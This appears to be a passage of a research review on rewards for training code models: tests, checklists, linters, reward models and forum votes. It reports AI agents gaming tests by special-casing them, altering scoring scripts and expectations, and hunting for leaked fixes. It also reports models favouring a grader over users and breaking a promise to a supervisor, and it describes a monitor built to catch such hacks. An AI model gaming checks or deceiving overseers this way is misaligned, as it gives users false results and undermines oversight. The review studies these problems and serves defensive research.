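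Newer agents have been harder for SWE-RM to judge. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used it to choose among eight attempts by each of two newer models. With Nemotron 3 Ultra it reached 61.6%, compared with 58.6% for a random choice and 76.2% for a perfect one. With Qwen 3.6 27B it reached 67.6%, compared with 64.5% for a random choice and 78.6% for a perfect one. Choosing from 8 attempts instead of 32 leaves less room for improvement, but Yao and colleagues also suspect that SWE-RM learned patterns specific to the older models in its training data. A reward model has the same problem within a single training run, because the policy keeps changing.

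Yao and colleagues replace the trained reward model with a checklist for each task. A strong language model compares past attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed, and lists what distinguished them, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. During training, the policy stops after 40 steps and a judge scores the unfinished attempt against the checklist, without running any tests. Policies trained this way solved 51.6% of held-out bugs, compared with 49.7% for policies trained on test results and 44.5% before training. The margin over training on test results is small, and each policy had only 250 training tasks. Still, the checklist scores and the test results agreed on only 60.9% of pairs of attempts, so a reward can apparently differ a lot from the tests and still teach a policy to pass them.

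### Cheaper signals

A static checker looks for faults in code without running it. Pylint, a common one for Python, reports problems such as undefined names, unreachable lines and poor style, and scores the code out of 10. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided that score by 10 and used it as a reward for two diffusion models, which write code by filling in masked text over many passes instead of from left to right. The next table shows the results for one of them, DiffuCoder, on two sets of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and on the harder LiveCodeBench. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.

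| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Answer contains code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |

Static checks worked better than test execution as a reward on all three benchmarks and took 9.4% less time per rollout. The training problems were hard for these models, so nearly every attempt failed its tests and the test reward stayed close to zero, but Pylint scores still varied among the failed attempts.

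Most of the 13-point gain on HumanEval probably had little to do with finding faults, because rewarding the model merely for producing an answer from which code could be extracted (third row) gave almost the same result. On the other two benchmarks, the advantage over tests was less than one point, from a single training run. For the second model, Dream-Coder, the Pylint reward gained 1.8 points over tests on HumanEval but reached only 4.0% on LiveCodeBench, about half the score from rewarding extractable code. A language model wrote the tests, and all the code was Python.

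Pylint also doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do. It would not flag that the set answer loses the order, and it would score `result = xs`, which removes nothing, about the same as a correct answer. So the results support using static checks for a policy that rarely passes tests, but give little reason to prefer them once it passes them often.

Another option is to reward the policy for being confident in its own answer, which needs no outside information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of this reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best one reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 training steps, while a test-based reward reached 15.4% after 100. All four then stalled or declined, and one fell to 9.3% by step 200. The policies had learned to shorten their answers, because high confidence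 is easier to reach in a short answer. By step 100 their answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer and had lost most of their reasoning.

### Judging web pages by using them

For web pages, the Qwen team replaced the single pass/fail result with a checklist, or rubric. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the 671 tasks had an average of 25.9 items each, covering whether the page works, what it contains, how it looks and how easy it is to use. A language model read the source code, looked at screenshots and marked the page against the list.

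This judge ranked eight coding models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but its choices matched people's in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. Guessing would score 50% if every comparison had a winner, or about 33% if ties were allowed. Errors on single pages can average out over hundreds of tasks, so the judge can still rank models well. Reinforcement learning compares only a few attempts at the same task, so the low agreement on individual comparisons is more worrying there.

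A judge that only reads code and looks at screenshots can't tell whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address. It is also open to reward hacking. During training, policies learned to raise their scores from the judge by writing longer and longer styling code and scripts.

The Qwen team's answer was to have the judge's software use the page, in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and a description of the page, then writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
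2. A program carries out the list in a real browser and records what happens on the screen.
3. A second model marks the recording and the source code against the checklist.

Planning all the actions at once takes less compute than having an agent choose each click after seeing the result of the last, and one bad decision doesn't affect the rest. Policies trained with this reward scored higher on held-out tasks than those trained with either static judge, and their code stayed about the same length. The reward depends mostly on what the page does, so extra code with no visible effect earns little. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four pages for each task and fine-tuned a model on the winners, which raised its score in an internal human evaluation from 78 to 84.

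### Where votes can fill the gap

Forum votes are plentiful for code fragments and explanations. They offer much less for whole web pages and almost nothing for changes to a large project, because forum users vote on answers, not on an agent's hundred-step attempt to fix a bug. For web pages and large projects, there is better evidence for using checklists and reward models trained on earlier test results.

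The case for using votes as rewards is strongest for explanations, because no test could check them. In the closest experiment so far, by Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk, the policy's scores barely changed, but the model was too small to show much about how votes could improve a large one. A developer would also need to compare model-written answers, which Rosset and colleagues' vote-trained reward model did poorly.

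For code fragments, the alternative to using votes as the reward is to rebuild the missing parts and write tests. That is worth doing for code that many people will reuse, but hardly for millions of old snippets.

Most execution-free reward models for code don't use votes. AceCoder's model, CodeScaler and SWE-RM all learned from test results, and even Yao and colleagues' checklists came from comparing attempts that passed with attempts that failed. In *Themis*, Paul and Gurevych (2026) observe that this reliance on execution limits training to judging whether self-contained code works. They tested more than 50 reward models and found that few were good at judging anything else. To broaden training, they assembled over 350,000 preference pairs covering five criteria and eight programming languages.

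A reward model trained on test results can score a code fragment or an explanation, but its training data contains no evidence about which ones are good. Votes reflect the biases of the people who cast them, but they do provide that evidence, so they are a more sensible starting point for these two kinds of answer than another model trained on test results.

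## How do tests reward the wrong code, and how do models exploit them?

Tests can pass a wrong program (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). If these errors are random, training usually still works, but more slowly. Errors that a model can learn to cause are much more harmful, even if they are rare at first.

### How random errors weaken the reward

Suppose a wrong program passes with probability a and a right one fails with probability b. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, a right program earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

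expected reward gap = 1 − a − b

A test's gap is the share of right programs it accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts, so a perfect test has a gap of 1. A single test written by CodeRM-8B, the small test-writing model from Ma and colleagues, accepted 11.2% of wrong programs and rejected 38.6% of right ones, a gap of 0.50. Pooling 100 of its tests raised the gap to 0.61, even though the pooled tests accepted more wrong programs.

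When a + b is below 1, correct programs earn more reward on average, and over many attempts the updates favour them. At exactly 1, passing carries no information about correctness. Above 1, training favours wrong programs. The faulty test that expected `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` passed the set answer and failed the three correct ones, so a and b were both 1 and the gap was −1.

Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't restore the lost signal. In a large group where a quarter of the programs are right, perfect tests make the advantage 2.31 higher for right programs than for wrong ones. With the single CodeRM-8B test, the average difference is 1.18.

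False positives do more damage than false negatives when correct programs are rare. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct. With perfect tests, the average advantage of correct programs would be 4.59 higher than that of wrong ones. Tests that fail a tenth of the correct programs lower this difference to 4.34, while tests that pass a tenth of the wrong ones lower it to 2.56. The gap in average reward is 0.9 in both cases, but in the second, wrong programs receive about two-thirds of all the rewards.

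Experimental results are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, Rad and colleagues added random errors to unit-test results. Their model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. It learned nothing when the gap was zero and collapsed when the gap was negative.

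Plesner and colleagues, also in the survey, found that randomly reversing the test results of whole groups made little difference to the policy when it affected no more than 15% of groups. Reversing 10% of individual results, however, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### When the tests and the instructions disagree

Many test errors are systematic because they come from the task itself. For example, the fail-then-pass check on tasks taken from GitHub can't catch tests that don't match the description. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team gives examples of descriptions that are only a few words long or refer to a private Slack discussion. Some tests check a feature unrelated to the description, and others require the program to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code. A policy that does exactly what the description asks could fail such a test every time.

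To find these tasks, the team built a judge from a language model that can explore the project, run commands and read the tests. The judge assesses whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. The team compared the judge's assessments with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and misses. The best version for judging clarity scored 94.7, but the best version for judging the match scored only 81.2, and it needed worked examples and the true fix to reach that score. To judge the match, the model has to work out from the source code which behaviour the tests cover.

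Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model on two benchmarks of real bugs, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The judge also makes mistakes, but a filter only has to remove enough bad tasks to make the remaining rewards more reliable.

Tests can also match the instructions but check too little. According to Gupta and Joshi, giving the HumanEval exercises 80 times as many tests lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. For MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of one model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. But only about half of such programs were wrong when inspected, so the larger set had errors too. Adding tests can replace false positives with false negatives. In an audit by Rajan, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites rejected the known correct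 fix.

### When a policy can find the errors

The formula treats a as a fixed number, but training can change it. Suppose a starts at 0.02 because 2% of a policy's wrong programs pass by using the same trick to exploit a weakness in the tests. Programs with the trick always earn the full reward of 1, so training makes the trick more common and a rises. Correct programs also earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor them over programs that use the trick. On a hard task, where an attempt without the trick might succeed one time in ten, using the trick earns ten times as much reward on average.

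Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, produced this effect on purpose with arithmetic problems. A model trained with a correct checker solved 85.6% of them. That rate fell to 0.6% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and to 64.3% when it also accepted any answer that began with "Certainly". The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward compared with solving the problem.

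A weakness in the tests therefore does harm only if the policy can find it and exploiting it yields more reward than solving the task. Real test suites have many weaknesses. In Rajan's audit, an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts got a known wrong fix past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. But the weak MBPP tests did surprisingly little harm when Zhang trained a policy on them. They inflated its training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on other problems, and wrong programs did not become more likely to pass during 800 training steps.

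Models can also learn reward hacking from the examples they imitate before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to hack, but their real performance levelled off rather than collapsing.

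### What coding agents do to pass tests

Agents that work on whole projects have more ways to cheat than a model writing one function. They can special-case the tests, for example by returning `[2, 4, 5, 3, 1]` for the one list that a test uses and leaving every other list unchanged. They can alter the tests or the scripts that score them. If a bug's fix is already public, they can look for it and copy it.

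The Qwen Team reviewed attempts by its model Qwen-Turbo on training tasks and counted behaviours of this kind. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
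| Tailoring the fix to the scoring program | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Altering the scoring setup | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Altering what the tests expect | 3.7 | 47.3 |

Most of these behaviours coincided with a below-average pass rate. That could mean the precautions worked, or that the agent tried them mainly on tasks it was already failing. Retrieving the solution was the clear exception, with a pass rate 12 points above average. It was rare, but reinforcement learning makes rare successes more common.

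The team then added a monitor to the training that checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a language model reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts, and those that keep recurring go on the list.

The next table shows how much of the ordinary pass rate on three benchmarks came from flagged attempts. An attempt that passed the tests counts as "clean" if it matched no pattern and "hacked" if it matched at least one. All figures are percentages of attempts, and the last two columns add clean and hacked passes together.

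| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 | 77.84 | 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 | 74.49 | 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 | 54.04 | 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 | 68.79 | 61.09 |

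Someone who looked only at test results would have chosen the policy trained without the monitor, because its pass rate was 7.7 points higher. Towards the end of that policy's training, the pass rate could stay high even as the clean pass rate fell sharply.

The 20-point rise in clean passes is harder to interpret because the monitor defines "clean". A shortcut that isn't on its list counts as clean, and training a policy to avoid matches can push it toward such shortcuts. Some flagged attempts may also have contained enough legitimate work to pass without the shortcut, in which case the first policy was better than its clean score suggests. Running both policies in an environment where no shortcuts are available would be a stronger test.

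Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built an environment of that kind to study finished models rather than to compare rewards. It had no network access and contained no trace of the published fixes. Gui gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. Nearly all the models, which included versions of DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax, still tried to recover the published fixes. They typically began by trying to write the fix themselves. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for later changes, then its deleted data, and finally the rest of the machine. In one run, a model wrote that the setup looked like a benchmark and kept searching.

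The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline. Its only flagged behaviour was checking installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui did not test GPT or Qwen models.

Attempts were more common on harder tasks, as would be expected, because a shortcut increases reward most where honest work rarely succeeds. Gui concludes that the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment involved no training, so it can't establish where the habit came from. Some of the searching may also be what a stuck programmer would do, although Gui did not count routine browsing of the project's history as an attempt.

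### Learning to follow the grader

Besides specific tricks, a policy might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader (whatever assigns its reward) scores highly and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this policy behaves just like one trying to help them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither style is more correct, so if both copies write in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences above users'.

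They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions favoured the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When two of these three conflicted with each other, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

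In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the coding task without breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

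Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. But the versions all come from one training run of one model, and they may differ from the o3 that people used because they had no safety training.

Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests were more inclined to follow the grader's preference. On a choice between two ways of building a list, documents about that preference shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained to reward-hack. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, reward-hacking training raised the shift from 2 to 15 points. Cheating on tests therefore seems to go with a broader tendency to follow the grader, at least in these two models.

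Fixing a weak test removes one shortcut but not the policy's tendency to exploit weak tests. The policy will appear to behave well on the repaired test because that test now rewards correct code.

### How policies exploit a reward built from votes

A reward model trained on votes has no tests to tamper with, but a policy can still raise its reward without writing better code. StackLLaMA exploited formatting by repeating code-block marks. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a less obvious exploit, answer length, in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, labelled by upvotes, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimisation.

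The policy's average answer grew from 203 tokens to 257 during training. To measure how much this raised the reward, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. About 53% of the gain remained, so roughly 47% came from length. On a set of general questions with human labels, length explained 98% of the gain. Votes on technical answers therefore reflected more than length, though those answers were already close to the length limit and had less room to grow.

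Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to 250 tokens. Language models standing in for human judges preferred this policy's answers to the original model's 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on votes and 57% for picking the longest of eight answers from the original model. The simulated judges may themselves favour long answers, so these figures don't show that the answers improved. Because rewarding length alone did about as well as training on votes, a good result on this kind of evaluation is no evidence that a vote-based reward taught the policy anything except length.

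When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model stopped favouring length, but its accuracy at predicting votes fell from 70% to 61.9%, so length had accounted for part of its apparent skill. Tripling the penalty for drifting from the starting model hardly helped, since answers still averaged 250 tokens. That penalty discourages unusual text, such as strings of code-block marks, but does little against somewhat longer answers because they are not unusual. The reward model was small by current standards, and in WorldPM larger reward models trained on votes relied less on length.

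The two signals therefore have largely different weaknesses. The next table shows the likely reward for several shortcuts, assuming that the test suite has the weakness that each shortcut exploits and that the vote-trained reward model receives only the final answer.

| Shortcut | Reward from tests | Reward from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Padding the explanation | No change | Often higher |
| Code-block marks with no code | 0 | Sometimes high |
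| Returning stored answers to known tests | Full | Low if the trick is obvious |
| Altering the tests | Full | No change |
| Copying the published fix | Full | Probably high |

Exploiting tests tends to be all or nothing, because a trick that passes every test gets the same reward as a perfect solution. By contrast, a reward biased towards length rises slightly with each extra sentence, so the policy can drift towards longer responses without any sudden jump in reward.

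### Would voters catch a test hack?

People would surely spot some hacks, such as a function that compares its input with one particular list and returns a stored result. But `sorted(set(xs))`, which passes the W3Docs test, looks like a tidy answer, and readers would notice the error only if they remembered that the question asked for the original order. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study misjudged about 15% of the correctness pairs, although nobody had written those programs to exploit a test.

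*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) provides some evidence on how well hacks can be detected. Its benchmark contains 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. A language model wrote the sessions, and software engineers checked them. The best language model tested, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on detection (a form of F1) when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Models did worse on hacks that depend on what the code means than on those visible in its form, while the engineers did well on both.

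This is encouraging for human review but is weaker evidence about votes. The engineers were looking for hacks and could read the whole session, about 26 messages on average. A forum voter usually sees only the finished answer, which can hide the hack completely. In one benchmark session, a user wants slow code to meet a time limit, and the assistant raises the limit instead of speeding up the code.

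Copied fixes are the hardest case for voters because the code is good. A reader comparing a copied fix with a clumsier one that the model worked out itself should vote for the copy, which serves that reader better. But rewarding copied fixes teaches the model to search for answers instead of working them out, and this does harm when it faces a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Neither a vote on the finished code nor a test can show whether the fix was copied.

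Most hacks would also never reach a voter, because a reward model scores the code during training. It was trained on votes on answers written by people who mostly had no tests to cheat, so its training data includes few examples of code written to fool a test suite. It might give an obvious trick a low score because the trick looks unlike a normal answer, but it has had little chance to learn to recognize a neat, plausible line of code that solves only the tested cases.

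## Do votes measure readability and idiom that tests miss?

Tests give the same reward to every program that passes. If votes measure something useful that tests miss, it should show up among answers that all work. The most direct check would be to compare pairs of answers to the same question that both pass a good set of tests, and see whether the more readable or idiomatic answer tends to have more votes. An answer's length, age and explanation also affect its votes, so the comparison would have to adjust for them.

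No published study appears to have tested whether votes on Stack Overflow answers capture readability and idiom that tests miss. The existing evidence comes from studies that don't check that the code works, use ratings of whole models instead of single answers, or use another kind of label instead of votes.

### The comparison that would settle it

In the running example, the dict, loop and OrderedDict answers all pass the ordinary test, which leaves three pairs. Developers who can't see the votes would first rate each answer for readability. An extended Bradley-Terry formula could then separate the influences on the vote:

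log-odds that a has more votes than b = w₁ × readability gap + w₂ × length gap + w₃ × age gap + w₄ × explanation gap

Each gap is the value for answer a minus the value for answer b, and the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If w₁ is clearly above zero, votes carry information about readability that tests lack. The same check works for idiom if idiom ratings replace the readability ratings.

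The OrderedDict and dict answers show why the formula has to include age. Suppose an answer four years older than its rival usually wins 80% of the time, a log-odds of 1.39, and readers' preference for the dict idiom lowers the OrderedDict answer's log-odds by 0.5. The older OrderedDict answer then has a log-odds of 0.89 and still wins 71% of the time. A simple count of wins would suggest that readers prefer the older idiom, because their preference for the newer one only reduces the older answer's win rate from 80% to 71%.

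The dict and loop answers are harder to separate. The dict answer is more idiomatic, but it is also shorter and faster, so the formula would need a term for speed. Readers may find the dict answer clear partly because it is short, so adjusting for the length of the code, unlike adjusting for the length of the surrounding prose, could remove some of the effect that the study is looking for.

Readability and idiom also need separate ratings. A beginner can follow the loop line by line, but understanding the dict answer requires knowing that dictionary keys are unique and keep their order. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study in which people found code with "expert" patterns more elegant, but it was not necessarily easier to understand.

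Finding enough pairs shouldn't be hard, since Stack Overflow has about 36 million answers. If the more readable answer won 55% of the time, about 800 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and the adjustments would require somewhat more. Writing the tests and collecting the ratings would take the most work. The sample would also be unrepresentative, because most snippets don't run as posted, and those that do are probably more self-contained.

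### What studies of Stack Overflow have found

*A large-scale comparative analysis of Coding Standard conformance in Open-Source Data Science* (2020) describes the study closest to this question, in which Bafatakis and colleagues (2019) ran Pylint on Python snippets from Stack Overflow and compared the results with vote scores. According to Figl and colleagues, the community preferred posts whose code had fewer style violations per statement. Voters may have been rewarding style, but people who write tidy code may also write correct code and clear explanations, so the association doesn't show which of these earned the votes.

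Timing could produce the same association. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) examined 59,398 answers to 3,323 questions for features associated with perceived usefulness. Delay after the question had the strongest correlation, at −0.50, so earlier answers tended to seem more useful. Longer answers and those with more code blocks or links did slightly better, and the author's reputation had a moderate effect. Readability had almost no effect, but the study measured it only for the prose, not the code. The questions studied had about 18 answers each, compared with about 1.5 across the site, so timing may matter less on an ordinary page.

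*GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025), which predicts the quality of Stack Overflow code from features of the posts, found that longer code tended to have more style violations. Longer answers also tend to get slightly more votes, so comparing votes with a raw count of violations could hide any preference voters have for clean code. Bafatakis and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting violations per statement.

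A pass/fail label from a linter (a program that checks code against style rules) would not work. Campos and colleagues ran ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, on 336,643 snippets from accepted answers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) reports that every snippet broke at least one rule, so all would get the same label, and that 82.9% of the violations were stylistic. This is probably partly because people who accept answers care little about style and partly because many of the rules don't suit short fragments.

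Figl and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running an experiment. They showed 91 people code snippets on an imitation of Stack Overflow and varied the comments in the code, the position of the answer and its displayed score. Comments don't change what a program does, so versions that differ only in their comments would get the same test results. People rated commented code as significantly more helpful than uncommented code. Novices also preferred comments grouped in a block to comments scattered through the code. The score and the position made no significant difference.

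So people notice at least one feature that helps readers and that tests don't measure. It is less certain that this affects votes, because participants had to rate what they saw, whereas most forum visitors can leave without voting. Developers also behave differently when they need an answer. Figl and colleagues cite a study in which developers often chose snippets by their score and by whether the asker had accepted them.

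### Models that follow style instructions also please people

A second kind of evidence compares whole models. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suspected that when programmers reject code that passes its tests, part of the reason is that the model didn't follow instructions about how to write it. Their paper, *SWE-IF*, was first posted in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*.

To measure this, they started from more than 800 rules in Ruff, a linter for Python, and added some instructions about documentation outside the code. They removed overlapping and niche rules, and any that an existing model already followed more than 90% of the time without losing correctness. That left 30 instructions, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. Nine concern style, nine concern the logic of the code, and the rest cover documentation, error handling and the choice of library. One limits each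 function to two branches, counting loops and "if" statements. The loop answer from the running example has two, so it would comply if it were placed inside a function.

Zhong and colleagues added these instructions to 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and tested 31 models. They then compared the results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. For each model they calculated

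combined score = α × share of instructions followed + (1 − α) × share of problems solved

and looked for the value of α that best matched the human ratings. On the practical tasks, the best match put 40% of the weight on instructions when they used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and 70% when they used the Spearman correlation, which considers only the order of the models. The contest problems gave similar weights.

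Zhong and colleagues plot their correlations without listing the values, but one can be calculated from the scores in their tables. Across the 30 models with a human rating, the Pearson correlation between that rating and compliance with a single instruction on the practical tasks is about 0.70. On the same tasks, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was more than 0.1 higher for compliance alone than for the problem-solving rate alone. On contest problems, the problem-solving rate was clearly the better predictor.

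The best mixture can never fit worse than either measure alone on the models used to choose it, because setting α to 0 or 1 gives the two separate measures. With only about 30 models, the improvement has to be large to mean much. Zhong and colleagues describe it as a clear margin, and the best value of α stayed between 0 and 1 in every variant they tried. The exact weights are less reliable because they depend on how widely each score varies between models.

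Some models don't fit the pattern. GPT-5 solved 46.5% of the practical tasks and followed 82.9% of single instructions. The smaller o4-mini did better on both, with 52.3% and 84.8%, yet people rated GPT-5 39 points higher. People evidently responded to something that neither measure captures, or used the models for different kinds of work.

LMArena's ratings also show how much presentation affects votes. The site publishes them with and without an adjustment for features such as length and formatting, and the adjustment reverses the order of two of the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude 4 Opus by 38 points without it, meaning people would choose Gemini's answer about 55% of the time, but trails by 11 points with it. Stack Overflow votes have no such adjustment unless somebody adds one.

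These results are hard to apply to readability, mainly because the voters on LMArena never gave the 30 instructions. A model that follows instructions well is probably also good at understanding what a user wants, and people may be voting for that. The results also compare models rather than individual answers, so they can't show that the more readable of two working answers wins more votes. They do show that the share of tests a model passes doesn't fully predict how much people like it.

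Copilot Arena, a platform on which programmers choose between candidate pieces of code, gives a more extreme result. According to Zhong and colleagues, its ranking of models correlates weakly or even negatively with scores on popular test-based benchmarks. Programmers may value qualities that the tests don't measure. But the benchmark problems may also differ from the code the programmers were writing, and a programmer who chooses quickly may choose code that doesn't work. The low correlation shows that preferences reflect something besides test performance, but it doesn't show that this is readability.

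### Can reward models recognise readable code?

If a reward model learns readability from votes, it should be able to pick the more readable of two programs. Paul and Gurevych built a benchmark that can check this, with about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. Each pair tests one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. The table shows how often five reward models preferred the program labelled as better. Random guessing would score 50%.

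| Reward model | Main training data | Correctness (%) | Readability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | Results of generated tests | 82.48 | 59.44 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Results of generated tests | 73.67 | 46.36 |
| CodeScaler-8B | Test results | 87.42 | 73.45 |
| WorldPM-72B-RLHFLow | Forum votes, then other preferences | 86.02 | 70.38 |
| Themis-RM-32B | Code preferences on all five criteria | 94.27 | 87.59 |

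CodeScaler, which was trained on test results, beat the vote-trained WorldPM on readability with a ninth of the parameters. The two AceCoder models were also trained on test results, but they judged readability poorly. WorldPM is 11 points ahead of the smaller one on readability and only about 4 points ahead on correctness, and the larger one did slightly worse than guessing on readability. Without CodeScaler, these results would suggest that votes teach readability and tests don't.

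The table can't isolate the effect of votes because these models also differ in size and starting model. A reward model that starts from a good general-purpose one may recognise readable code before its developers add any votes or test results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model the same size as CodeScaler, scored 75.05% on readability, slightly more than CodeScaler. So CodeScaler's score doesn't show that test results teach readability either.

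After training on votes, WorldPM was trained further on a conventional preference dataset, which could account for some of its score. A fairer comparison is with other general-purpose reward models of about 70 billion parameters. The five in the benchmark scored between 65.78% and 75.45% on readability, which puts WorldPM in the middle. Training on fifteen million pairs of votes gave it no visible advantage over these models, although some of them may also have learned from forum data.

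Another problem is that the labels don't come from votes. Nearly all of the 1,499 readability pairs come from GitHub commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code. Paul and Gurevych searched for single-file changes meant to improve style, and used several language models to confirm that purpose. They kept only changes that the project had accepted and not reversed. The version after the change counts as the better one. A language model then wrote a request that either version would satisfy.

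These labels record a decision by somebody who worked on the code, which is arguably better evidence of readability than a vote. But they always mark the newer version as better, while votes tend to favour older code. If a developer replaced `OrderedDict.fromkeys(xs)` with `dict.fromkeys(xs)`, the benchmark would label the dict version as better, although the invented votes in the running example favour OrderedDict. A reward model that learned outdated idioms from votes could therefore score lower on this benchmark, even if it had also learned the voters' taste for clear code.

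Themis-RM has the advantage here because its training data includes commits of the same kind, though from earlier dates and other projects. It also receives an instruction that names the criterion to judge. When Paul and Gurevych gave the 8-billion-parameter version an instruction listing all five criteria instead, its readability score fell from 86.06% to 82.52%.

Their experiments with that version are more informative than the comparison between different reward models, because the starting model and training method stay the same. The next table shows the effect of changing the code preferences used in training.

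| Training preferences | Correctness (%) | Readability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.31 | 62.34 |
| Readability only | 76.56 | 71.11 |
| All five criteria | 91.75 | 86.06 |

Training on correctness alone gave nearly the full correctness score but left readability only 12 points above guessing. This is good evidence that a reward can track correctness closely and still miss most of what makes code readable. Adding the other criteria did not lower the correctness score, and it raised readability well above the score from readability data alone, perhaps because the other preferences gave the model many more examples of careful changes to code.

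Model size matters less for readability than training data does. The smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 78.79%, about 8 points higher than WorldPM, which has 72 billion.

Before training their models on code preferences, Paul and Gurevych trained them on more than 110,000 pairs that mostly reflect broader ideas of a good answer, such as relevance and helpfulness. Leaving out this earlier stage lowered readability from 82.55% to 80.58% in a version without some additional training objectives. General preferences may therefore help a little, but preferences about the code itself help much more.

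### Is there one taste to learn?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which works best when people broadly agree. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) measured how much experienced programmers agree. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in one respect: commenting, division into functions, computational complexity or readability. For the first two, a language model wrote the second version and the researchers reviewed it.

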